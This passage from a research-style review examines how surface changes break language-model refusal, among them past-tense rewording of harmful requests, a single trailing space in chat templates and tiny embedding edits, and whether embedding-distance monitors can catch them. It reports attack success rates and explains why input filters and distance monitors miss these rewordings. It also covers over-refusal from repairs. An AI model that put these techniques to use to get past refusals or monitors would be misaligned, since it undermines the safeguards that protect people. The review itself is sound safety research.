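# Small wording and format changes that break refusal, and whether input distance can detect them

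## Refusal training, input drift and the distance between texts

Companies that release language models train them to decline harmful requests, and before release they test how reliably the models do so on a fixed set of requests. People who later use the model will word their requests differently. For example, the harmless questions "How do people make candles?" and "How did people make candles?" differ only in tense. A model might give much the same answer to both, or it might answer the first with instructions and the second with history. A distance measure, which is a formula that scores how different two texts are, will usually give this pair a small score. Some developers would like to use such scores to decide whether an old safety test still applies. That works only if a small distance between texts goes with a small change in what the model does.

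A change of tense is one of many surface-level changes, which alter a request's wording, tense, layout, style, language or role framing but leave its purpose largely the same. Inputs also change when nobody is trying to get round a refusal. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods for machine learning, notes that the data a model meets in real use often differ in distribution from its training data, and that performance then usually gets worse. For a chat model, much of this is benign drift, meaning that the inputs change but the model's behaviour gets no less safe, as when more people type on phones. A safety-relevant shift is a change in the inputs that raises the rate of unsafe compliance, meaning responses that give useful help with a harmful request.

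### How refusal training works

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller, chosen collection. In supervised fine-tuning, this collection pairs requests with good answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal, and training makes that refusal more probable, token by token. The refusals look rather alike. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from one safety dataset and found that most of the refusals opened by declining and then gave a reason.

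Preference training usually follows. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does this through a separate model that learns to predict the preferences, while direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. When the preferred answer is a refusal, both methods make the model more likely to refuse.

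Safety examples are a small part of a model's training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the full training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. About 90,000 (4%) of the 2.27 million prompts in the smaller reasoning model's supervised fine-tuning set came from safety collections. No set of examples can include every wording of every harmful request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, point out that refusal therefore has to generalize "from a few examples per harmful behavior".

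Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 2,500 English seed prompts into 1.8 million harmful and harmless variants in 44 languages and fine-tuned several open models on the result. For Olmo-3-7B, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the model complies with unsafely) fell from 21.5% to 2.9% on a multilingual test, with one response per prompt and another language model as judge. Across the models they trained, safety improved nearly as much in languages absent from the training data as in the languages it included. The fine-tuning also raised Olmo's rate of over-refusal (declining harmless requests) from 2.7% to 19.8% on harmless prompts built to resemble the harmful ones.

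### Mismatched generalization

Most later work on why refusal fails to carry over to some phrasings starts from the explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow instructions in some languages, formats and encodings without learning to refuse harmful requests in them. The paper calls this mismatched generalization. On this account, a bigger model may be worse off, because it learns more forms of text and its safety training may not keep up. The paper also proposes a second cause, competing objectives, in which training to follow instructions pulls against training to refuse.

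They studied attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 but could not inspect the models' training data, so the mismatch was a hypothesis that fitted the failures. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues reported a wider test with mixed results. They put 200 harmful requests to eight open models in English and in translation, again with one response per prompt and a model as judge. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct complied with none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones, as the hypothesis predicts for a model with mostly English safety data. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 0.4% of the translated requests. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct complied less often in translation (5.3%) than in English (13.0%), which limited safety data in other languages cannot explain.

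Coverage may not be the only problem. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which student systems learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Some students flew a simulated quadcopter, and others were language-model agents doing customer-relations work. The students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the tasks they trained on, but on new tasks they copied the safe teacher considerably less well than the unsafe one. Carrying out such tasks differs greatly from declining a question in chat, but the result suggests that safe behaviour can be harder to generalize than unsafe behaviour, even when students learn both equally well in training.

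### Embeddings and cosine similarity

If refusal fails on unfamiliar inputs, one response is to measure how unfamiliar an input is. An input-distance measure scores how far an input, or a batch of inputs, is from a reference set, usually the inputs used in the safety assessment. Most of these measures start by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets texts be compared as points in a space. An encoder produces the embedding, and is normally a different and much smaller model than the one under test.

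The usual way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, taken as arrows from the origin. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. Let $u=(4,3)$ and $v=(3,4)$. The top is $4\times3+3\times4=24$, each arrow has length $\sqrt{16+9}=5$, and the similarity is $24/25=0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. Let $w=(8,6)$. Its similarity to $u$ is $50/(5\times10)=1$, the maximum, even though $w$ is 5 units from $u$ and $v$ is only about 1.4 units from $u$. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the arrows and ignores their lengths, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the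 cosine distance, which is 0.04 for $u$ and $v$.

What the angle means depends on how the encoder learned. Most modern encoders go through contrastive training, which, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes it, pulls the embeddings of similar texts together and pushes those of dissimilar texts apart. One version, in *Sentence-BERT* (2019), uses triplets: an anchor sentence $a$, a matching sentence $p$ and a non-matching sentence $n$. The training penalty is

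$$\max\big(\|a-p\|-\|a-n\|+\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

and it vanishes once the match is closer to the anchor than the non-match is, by at least the margin $\epsilon$.

The encoder is meant mostly for search. Someone who searches for "making candles at home" should find a page headed "How to pour your own candles", so the encoder works better the more it ignores differences between paraphrases. It learns to ignore whatever its training pairs treat as unimportant, and nobody chose those pairs with another model's refusals in mind.

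### How far small changes move a text

There is a direct measurement of tense, though an old one. For *COSTRA 1.0* (2019), Barančíková and Bojar had annotators rewrite 150 Czech sentences in fifteen ways, then compared each rewrite with its original using LASER, a multilingual encoder of the time. Some of the averages:

| Change to the sentence | Average cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|
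| Smallest edit that significantly changes the meaning | 0.945 |
| Moved into the past | 0.915 |
| Moved into the future | 0.909 |
| Opposite meaning | 0.902 |
| More formal style | 0.850 |
| Paraphrase in different words | 0.827 |

Changing a sentence's tense moved it about half as far as a faithful paraphrase did, and reversing its meaning moved it roughly as far as changing the tense. The averages closely followed the share of letters that the two sentences had in common (a correlation of 0.934), so LASER was largely measuring spelling. Better encoders have appeared since, but *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (Barančíková and Bojar, 2025) tested nine models on these sentences, and none beat random vectors at placing paraphrases closer to the original than rewrites that changed the meaning. The annotators had deliberately made those comparisons hard by using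 paraphrases that shared few words with the original.

English encoders are also influenced by wording, though the effect varies more between models. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, attributes this to how people write, since they reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace nearly all the words when they paraphrase it. He audited a guard in a deployed system that was meant to catch rewrites that had drifted from the original instruction. It caught 0 of 56 edits that broke the meaning. One edit changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96, but the guard raised an alarm only below 0.60. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, however, the two strongest encoder set-ups ranked them correctly 79% to 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. His corpora were small, with ten pairs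 per condition, but they are enough to rule out the blanket claim that embeddings cannot represent a reversal. *ALEE* (2026), a test across many languages, found that explicit negation was the easiest of four changes of meaning for encoders to detect, but no encoder detected them all.

Layout changes have a less predictable effect on distance. Extra spaces, changed capitals and missing punctuation alter the tokens that a language model receives. *perturber* (2026), a tool that makes such edits automatically, includes twelve worked cases in which an edit made a model's answer wrong. An encoder may not register these edits at all. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that added spaces left some embedding models' scores unchanged and shifted others. In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), a study of document search, changes of case, punctuation and accents had small effects, while conversational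 noise in a query lowered its cosine similarity by 20% to 40%.

That last figure is a problem for using distance to detect dangerous inputs. Harmless chatty filler seems able to move a text much farther than a change of tense would, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different encoders and different texts.

### One text or a whole batch

Monitors use distances in two ways. The first is a single-input score, which compares one text with the reference set, for instance by measuring its similarity to the nearest tested input. The monitor flags the text if the score crosses a threshold. Other single-input scores include Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the reference set, and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The drawback of such a monitor is that it can flag harmless inputs, and the share of them it flags is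 its false alarm rate. The second is a batch statistic, which compares a whole collection of texts, such as a week of traffic, with the reference set. The simplest batch statistic is the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets.

Two averages always differ a little, even when both collections come from the same source, so a batch statistic needs a two-sample test to check whether the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. One way to do this is to pool all the texts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, measure the gap again, and repeat a few thousand times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps from the random splits, chance is a poor explanation and the result counts as drift.

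Monitors that score single inputs and monitors that compare batches miss different things. Suppose that similarity to the reference average varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.10. If every input's similarity falls by 0.02, the change is too small to detect in any single input's score. It is easy to detect between two batches of 1,000 texts, because the difference in their average similarity has a sampling error of only about 0.0045. If instead five of the 1,000 inputs are reworded harmful requests, each 0.10 less similar than before, the batch average falls by only 0.0005, well below that sampling error.

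### From similarity to safety

The inference that all this measuring is meant to support runs: "inputs still look like those we tested, so the tested refusal rate still holds." It needs a premise about the model. Write $r(x)$ for the probability that the model gives unsafe compliance on a harmful request $x$, and $d(x,y)$ for the distance between two requests. Pair each deployed harmful request with a tested one, and suppose that for every pair

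$$|r(x)-r(y)|\le L\,d(x,y)$$

for some constant $L$. Then the rate of unsafe compliance in deployment differs from the tested rate by at most $L$ times the average distance within the pairs. With $L=0.2$ and an average distance of 0.1, the tested rate is good to within 2 percentage points. With $L=10$ the same distance allows a difference of 100 points, and the guarantee is empty. So refusal has to vary little among nearby inputs, and contrastive training does nothing to make sure of that, since the encoder and the language model learned separately and from different data.

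Building the reference set only from examples known to be safe does not help much. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, scored model responses by their similarity to the average safe response. On two human-labelled datasets, this method ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 46% to 55% of the time, which is about chance. Using unsafe examples as well raised that to between 59% and 74%. Kadadekar scored responses rather than inputs, but the same limitation applies to inputs, because an average of safe examples does not show in which direction the unsafe ones lie.

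Whether $L$ is small in practice is an empirical question, and the results for ordinary paraphrase are somewhat reassuring. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, paraphrasing raised attack success by at most 3.7 points on one set of prompts and did not raise it on the other. But they also filled each prompt template with several different specifics, and templates that failed with only some of them produced 60% to 100% of all the unsafe answers. Trying a single filling per template missed about half of the templates that could fail. This is not a clean test of surface-level change, because a new filling changes what the request is about as well as how it reads. Changing the tense is closer to a clean test, and the evidence there suggests that $L$ is not small. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that moving harmful requests into the past tense was often enough to undo a refusal.

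## Harmful requests put in the past tense

In 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested models that newer ones have since replaced. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, malware and harassment. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reword each request up to 20 times as a question about the past, with some randomness so that the versions differed. They counted the attack as successful on a request if at least one version got an unsafe reply.

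Three automatic judges scored the replies. GPT-4 rated each one from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as unsafe. Llama-3 70B, a model from Meta, labeled each reply safe or unsafe, with instructions to label it unsafe only if it contained specific details. The table leaves out the third judge, a rule-based program that looks unreliable. It counted 34% of the direct, present-tense requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two judges counted 1%.

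| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense, 20 tries (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense, 20 tries (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense, 20 tries (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
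| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Rewriting requests in the past tense raised the success rate on every model under every judge, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the judge. On GPT-4o, the rate rose from 1% to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge and from 1% to 65% with Llama-3.

R2D2 did worst. Its developers had trained it specifically to resist attacks, but the attacks in that training add a computer-optimized string of characters to a request. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried such strings, and by the Llama-3 judge they worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to GPT-4o. Ordinary-looking questions about the past worked on GPT-4o most of the time, which is a bad sign for any monitor that looks for strange inputs.

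### One try against twenty

Part of the 88% might come from repeated attempts, since an attacker with 20 tries has more chances to succeed. But even on the first attempt, past-tense rewording succeeded for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with 1% for the direct requests.

If direct requests succeed 1% of the time on average, repetition alone can raise the success rate over 20 independent tries to at most $1-0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, and only if every request has the same chance of success. In practice the gain is probably smaller. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a baseline that repeats plain harmful requests. Repetition raised the success rate from 4.6% to 7% on GPT-4o and from 3.2% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was much larger on GPT-3.5, from 31% to 56%. These starting rates differ a lot from those in the 2024 experiment, where the GPT-4 judge found that GPT-3.5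 Turbo complied with none of the direct requests, so only the size of the gain is worth comparing.

The past-tense success rates also level off, often after about ten tries. If every request to GPT-4o had a 57% chance of succeeding on each try, the success rate would reach 92% after three tries. It reached only 88% after 20, so some requests must fail nearly every time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the attack worked almost perfectly on most models for hacking, fraud, economic harm and government decisions, and less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. They suspect that requests in the weaker categories contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense. The attack also worked less well on very specific requests, such as one for a poem praising a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge.

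### The future tense

Rewording the requests in the future tense worked less well than using the past tense on every model, though usually far better than asking directly. With 20 tries per request, it succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o but only 5% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judged by GPT-4.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two hypotheses for the difference, but their experiment cannot separate them. The fine-tuning data may contain more harmful requests about the future or hypothetical events, so models get more training in refusing them. Or models may treat questions about the future as more dangerous because they sound like plans, and questions about the past as harmless history. The exact wording of the instruction for future-tense rewording is unclear, because the paper's appendix prints the past-tense instruction in its place. This is presumably a copying error, given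 how much the results differ.

In the Czech experiment described earlier, changing a sentence to the past or the future tense moved it almost equally far from the original. If that roughly holds for English requests and newer encoders, a single distance threshold could not separate the two changes, even though their effects on Claude 3.5 Sonnet were very different (53% for the past tense and 5% for the future tense).

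### Reasoning models and an input filter

The two o1 models from OpenAI were early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI had trained them to reason about its usage policies, but some harmful requests put in the past tense still succeeded. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in these cases the summary of the model's reasoning often described the request as possibly harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical.

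However, the answers were often less useful to an attacker. When asked for something in the past tense, an o1 model might explain in general terms how people write a certain kind of article without writing one. Some replies left out the detailed steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion acknowledge that some replies scored as successes don't fit OpenAI's definition of a jailbreak, so the 84% and 78% in the table are probably too high as measures of how often the replies would help an attacker.

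OpenAI had also put an input filter in front of the o1 models that blocked some requests before the model could answer. On average, it blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. This is the part of the experiment closest to a deployed input monitor. The researchers had no access to the filter and did not try to evade it, yet the rewording reduced its block rate by about two thirds. Such a filter is at least designed to recognize harm, while a distance measure detects only difference and would need some other advantage to do better.

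### Training the weakness away

Adding past-tense examples to the training data removes most of the weakness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests with short refusals and mixed them with ordinary conversations in several proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each mixture and tested the resulting models on the other 50 requests. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

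| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success, 20 tries (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 50 test requests, 24% is 12 requests and 2% is one. The mildest repair looks worthwhile, since it cut attack success by two thirds and added three points of over-refusal. Reducing attack success to zero increased over-refusal much more, and the model declined more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off.

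They did not measure over-refusal on harmless questions about the past. A model could pass their attack test by learning to refuse harmful requests in any tense, which is the aim, or by refusing past-tense questions more often in general, including harmless ones. To find out which happened, someone would have to ask the repaired model a few hundred harmless questions about the past, such as how people used to make candles.

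A later attempt at a more precise repair also increased refusals of harmless prompts. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, looked for the attention heads involved in the failure. A model has hundreds of these components, which carry information between the tokens of a text. They rescaled the output of the heads they found, fine-tuned the model to refuse with the rescaling in place, and then removed the rescaling. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of past-tense requests fell from 42% to 8% (20 rewordings, GPT-4.1 as judge), but over-refusal on a set of deliberately difficult harmless prompts rose from 29% to 67%. The paper presents this as a good balance, and it compares well with ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, which brought success to 0% and over-refusal to 98.5%. Still, refusing two thirds of those harmless prompts is a serious drawback. Park and colleagues also appear to have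 trained and tested on rewordings of the same 100 requests, whereas Andriushchenko and Flammarion held out half of theirs.

These over-refusal figures come from different tests, and the rate depends heavily on the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declined 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts in XSTest, an older test of over-refusal that includes many harmless questions. The same models declined 15% to 45% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set. A developer who checked a past-tense repair only on the older test could easily miss an increase in over-refusal.

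### Is it still the same request?

The change of tense alters one word in the candle example, but many of the rewordings in the 2024 experiment altered more. Some of the original requests told the model to write something, and the rewording asked how people used to do that kind of thing. A harmless equivalent is changing "Write a birthday poem for my sister" to "How did people write birthday poems?" A fair answer to the new question is a little literary history, without a poem. So the experiment mixes a change of tense with a change from an order to a question, and sometimes with a change in what the person is asking for.

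If the past tense really turns the request into a different one, the model may be right to answer it, and the result is less alarming than it looks. The judging method partly guards against this, because the judges compared each reply with the original request, and the Llama-3 judge was instructed to look for specific harmful details. A model that supplied only history should have scored low, but GPT-4o still scored 65%. So for most of the requests, the answer to the historical question seems to have contained what was originally requested. That makes sense for general knowledge, because an accurate account of how people did something is often close to a set of instructions for doing it.

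Other evidence suggests that the historical framing helps these requests get past refusal. The o1 models' vaguer answers fit this, as do the failures on requests for one particular piece of writing. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found the same weakness in image generators, where mechanically changing the verbs worked much less well than rewording the request more fully as history.

The future-tense results roughly test whether the effect depends on historical framing, since a question about the future cannot be a request for history. GPT-4o's 61% suggests that much of the effect on that model does not need historical framing and may come from changing an order into a question. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the past tense seems to matter a great deal. Present-tense questions about what people do would be a cleaner test because they keep the question form and drop the history, but Andriushchenko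 and Flammarion did not run that comparison.

To find how tense affects the models internally, Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activity of single attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. With the best head, it distinguished past-tense from present-tense prompts 77% of the time. Switching off the identified heads lowered the success rate of past-tense requests by 4 to 13 points across four models, while switching off random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2. They conclude that these heads detect the past tense and that the model then treats the request as a historical enquiry, so refusal never starts. The intervention is decent evidence that tense itself plays a part, but a fairly small one, because past-tense requests to Llama-3.1-8B still succeeded 29% of the time with the heads off, down from 42%.

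### What a distance measure would have to notice

Nobody seems to have published embedding distances for the request pairs in this experiment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion do not report any, and neither do Park and colleagues, whose classifier on the attention heads comes closest to such a measurement. The distances would be easy to compute because Andriushchenko and Flammarion released their code and the successful rewordings. A useful study would compare rewordings that broke refusal, rewordings that did not, and harmless questions put in the past tense in the same way.

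Until someone does this, the Czech averages allow a rough estimate of $L$, the constant from the previous section that limits how fast unsafe compliance can change with distance. On the first try, unsafe compliance by GPT-4o rose by 56 percentage points. If the rewordings moved the requests by 0.085 in cosine distance, the average for Czech sentences changed into the past tense, $L$ would have to be at least $0.56/0.085$, or about 6.6. The rewordings changed more than the tense, so 0.173, the average for a full paraphrase, may be a fairer guess, which gives an $L$ of at least 3.2. Even with $L$ at 3.2, an average distance of 0.1 between deployed and tested requests would mean that the rate of unsafe compliance could differ by 32 points, too much for a safety argument.

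A better encoder might place the past-tense versions farther away, especially where the rewording asks for something different, but it would also move the harmless question about candles, for the same reason. A monitor sensitive enough to flag the dangerous rewordings would also flag history homework questions, unless it could recognize the harmful topic as well as the tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the attack's success mainly to mismatched generalization, because past-tense requests lie outside the refusal examples used in fine-tuning. They also suggest that models represent the past and present tenses differently, whereas a sentence and its translation have similar representations. The mixed results on translated requests in the previous section suggest that refusal carries over to translations less reliably than this implies. If Andriushchenko and Flammarion are right,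 the distance that matters is between a request and the refusal examples, as the model represents them. Outside companies rarely have those examples. A monitor normally compares new inputs with the safety assessment or with past traffic, and past traffic contains so many past-tense questions that the tense would not make a request stand out.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Park and colleagues' figures before any repair are a partial retest, though on small open models from 2024. Past-tense success ranged from 28% on OLMo-2-7B to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B. One of the four models, Gemma-2 9B, was also in the original experiment, where its rate was 74%, compared with 38% here. The model had not changed, but Park and colleagues used a newer judge (GPT-4.1), a different system message and new rewordings, any of which could account for the drop. Differences this large make it hard to judge progress by comparing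 success rates from separate papers.

The most direct evidence on larger models comes from summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI's *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that the Claude models were particularly vulnerable to the past tense, refusing a direct request about promoting racism but giving detailed information when asked about the past. How bad that is is debatable, since the history of racist propaganda is a normal subject of study. The AI Track's *OpenAI and Anthropic Cross-Evaluate AI Models for Safety, Alignment, and Misuse Resistance* also calls the past-tense weakness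 significant, but adds that the automatic grader made errors and that manual review suggested Claude's jailbreak weaknesses were smaller than the scores implied.

Safety training has changed since then. For example, all the GPT-5 models use a new approach called safe-completions, according to OpenAI's system card. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment on the leading language models of late 2026, so their past-tense success rate is unknown, though it is probably well below GPT-4o's 57% on a first try. The best indirect evidence is *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, with one attempt each and no feedback. Counting only replies that the study confirmed as harmful, these requests succeeded 3.0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% on Claude Fable 5. The rate rose to 7.6% on Fable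 5.1, a minor update to Fable 5. Persuasion is a different kind of rewording from a change of tense, but the rise shows that a weakness reduced in one version can return in the next.

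## Single characters, templates and tiny changes to embeddings

A much smaller change than changing the tense can also undo a refusal. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe how a mistake in another experiment added a space to the end of the input to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. The model then answered harmful requests that it normally refused.

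They then tested this on eight small open models, all long since superseded. Each model gave one reply to each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They counted a reply as unsafe if it contained none of a list of common refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". This check is crude, but when the researchers read 80 of the replies themselves, they reached the same verdict on 74.

| Model | Unsafe replies, normal input | Unsafe replies, one space added at the end |
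|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The paper counts six of the eight models as vulnerable, but the evidence is weak for two of them. Falcon already answered most of the requests without the space, and MPT's increase of six percentage points is small for a test of 100 requests. The space made a large difference on the other four models. Larger models were not necessarily safe, as Vicuna-13B went from answering 1% of the requests to answering 72%.

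### What a chat template does

A language model receives one continuous run of tokens, so the software around a chat model uses a chat template to mark who is speaking. The template is a fixed frame with a slot for the user's message. A typical template starts with general instructions from the developer (the system prompt), followed by a label for the user, the user's message ("How do people make candles?") and a label for the assistant, after which the model starts writing. Formats differ between model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different markers for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and the Gemma template has no place for a system prompt.

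Developers normally use one template throughout fine-tuning, so the model learns to refuse many different requests, but always inside that template. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why such a small change to the template can matter so much.

On Vicuna-7B, the space increased unsafe replies only when it came at the very end of the template, after the assistant's label. At the start of the template, or just before or after the user's message, it left the rate of unsafe replies at 3%. Users of a commercial chatbot can't reproduce the effect by typing a stray space, because they don't have access to the template. An engineer setting up an open model could easily add the space by mistake, though. Most of the models also gave more unsafe replies inside another model's template.

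The end of the template matters because the reply starts there, and the first token often determines whether the reply is a refusal. In an example from *SDialog* (2025), the model gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that in several model families, the internal activity at the assistant's label clearly separates harmful from harmless content. An extra token after that label is placed between this signal and the first word of the reply.

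### Why a space worked

Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space on its own is a rare token. Lin and colleagues tokenized 10,000 web texts and found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. They think the added space prompts the model to start a numbered list, which takes it past the point where it would have refused. None of the models began a reply with a number under the normal template, but many did once the space was added. The two Llama models still did not.

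Llama-2 normally begins every reply with a space, apparently because of its fine-tuning, so a space there is not unusual. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B on 1,000 ordinary examples, with or without a space at the start of each. The added space then produced unsafe replies to 23% of requests when the model had been trained with the spaces and 99% when it had been trained without them. Training with the spaces did not protect the model against other added characters.

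Numbered lists don't explain the results for those other characters as well. On Vicuna-7B, a less-than sign gave 91% and a hashtag 87%, while a new line gave 26% and a period 14%. Some of this is an artefact of the judge, because characters other than the space more often produced gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase. Two spaces, a larger edit than one, gave only 21%, compared with 100% for one.

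A monitor that embeds only the user's message would measure a distance of exactly zero between all these inputs and the tested ones, because the message is the same. Ordinary quality tests might not reveal the problem either, since Mistral-7B's score on a set of school maths problems fell only from 38.7% to 36.3% with the space. Comparing the deployed template with the tested one, character by character, is effective and much simpler than using an embedding.

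### Newer results on formatting

Whitespace at the start of a reply still matters in some recent experiments. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned for chat. The researchers started each reply with "Okay," and changed only the whitespace in front of it. This made the models safer, raising refusals of unsafe requests from 38.3% to 81.9% and reducing harmful responses from 42.4% to 0.2%.

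Templates also affect safety when used in later training, but not in a consistent direction. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with its template was less safe on one measure, and safer on another, than the same model fine-tuned without it.

Most layout changes in real use happen inside the user's message. The edits in *perturber* include line breaks from pasted emails and tabs in place of spaces. There is little evidence on how such edits affect refusal in current models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to individual words and added context lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance about as much as that of open models, but it measured task success rather than refusal. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), an exploratory study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, did measure refusal. Small edits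 that kept the meaning flipped more than 20% of refusals for some requests for harmful text, such as ransom notes, but none for working malware, a difference that an average over all the requests would hide.

### Nearly identical embeddings, different answers

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, edited token embeddings directly instead of changing the text. Every token in a language model's vocabulary has its own embedding, a fixed list of numbers (*Test-Time Safety Alignment*, 2026). The model's first layer works on these lists, which are different from the whole-text embeddings that an encoder produces.

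To test a defence, Easley and Farquhar ran an automatic search that adjusted the embedding numbers for each harmful request step by step to draw out a harmful reply. When the search could change all the numbers, it succeeded on 95% of requests to Gemma 2 9B as released and on 49% after their strongest defence. These rates count one optimized version per request, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging success.

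They considered limiting how far the search could move the embeddings, but the successful embeddings had barely moved. Compared with the originals, their norms (lengths) and cosine similarities were "very close to 1". The paper gives no exact figures. Suppose the similarity was 0.99 and the edit took a request from near-certain refusal to near-certain compliance. Then $L$, the constant that limits how fast unsafe compliance can change with distance, would be about 100, and an average distance of 0.01 would give no guarantee about unsafe compliance.

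Ordinary users cannot send these edited embeddings, because the text they type becomes tokens, each with a fixed list of numbers, and the edited lists fall between those of real tokens. Feeding in the edited numbers requires running the model oneself and bypassing the tokenizer. The search could adjust a number by as little as 0.000002, whereas 99% of the sampled differences between real tokens were larger than 0.025. When a similar search had to produce real tokens, its success on the released Gemma model fell to 57%, even with 60 added tokens, ten tries per request and human graders. The experiment refutes any general rule that nearby embeddings get the same answer, but real texts may never come that close together and still differ so much in effect.

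Easley and Farquhar also report internal representations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 for completely different replies, and near 0 or -1 for identical ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the models contained backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) and the researchers had trained them to represent the same bad reply differently with and without the trigger.

### Random noise and the differences between requests

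A search finds the worst case. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, instead added random noise to the embeddings of the user's message and left the template clean. He tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on AdvBench requests, and sampled many replies to each noisy copy of a request. At the standard sampling temperature (a setting for how random the replies are), he models the probability of an unsafe reply as

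$$p = e^{-\alpha-\eta}$$

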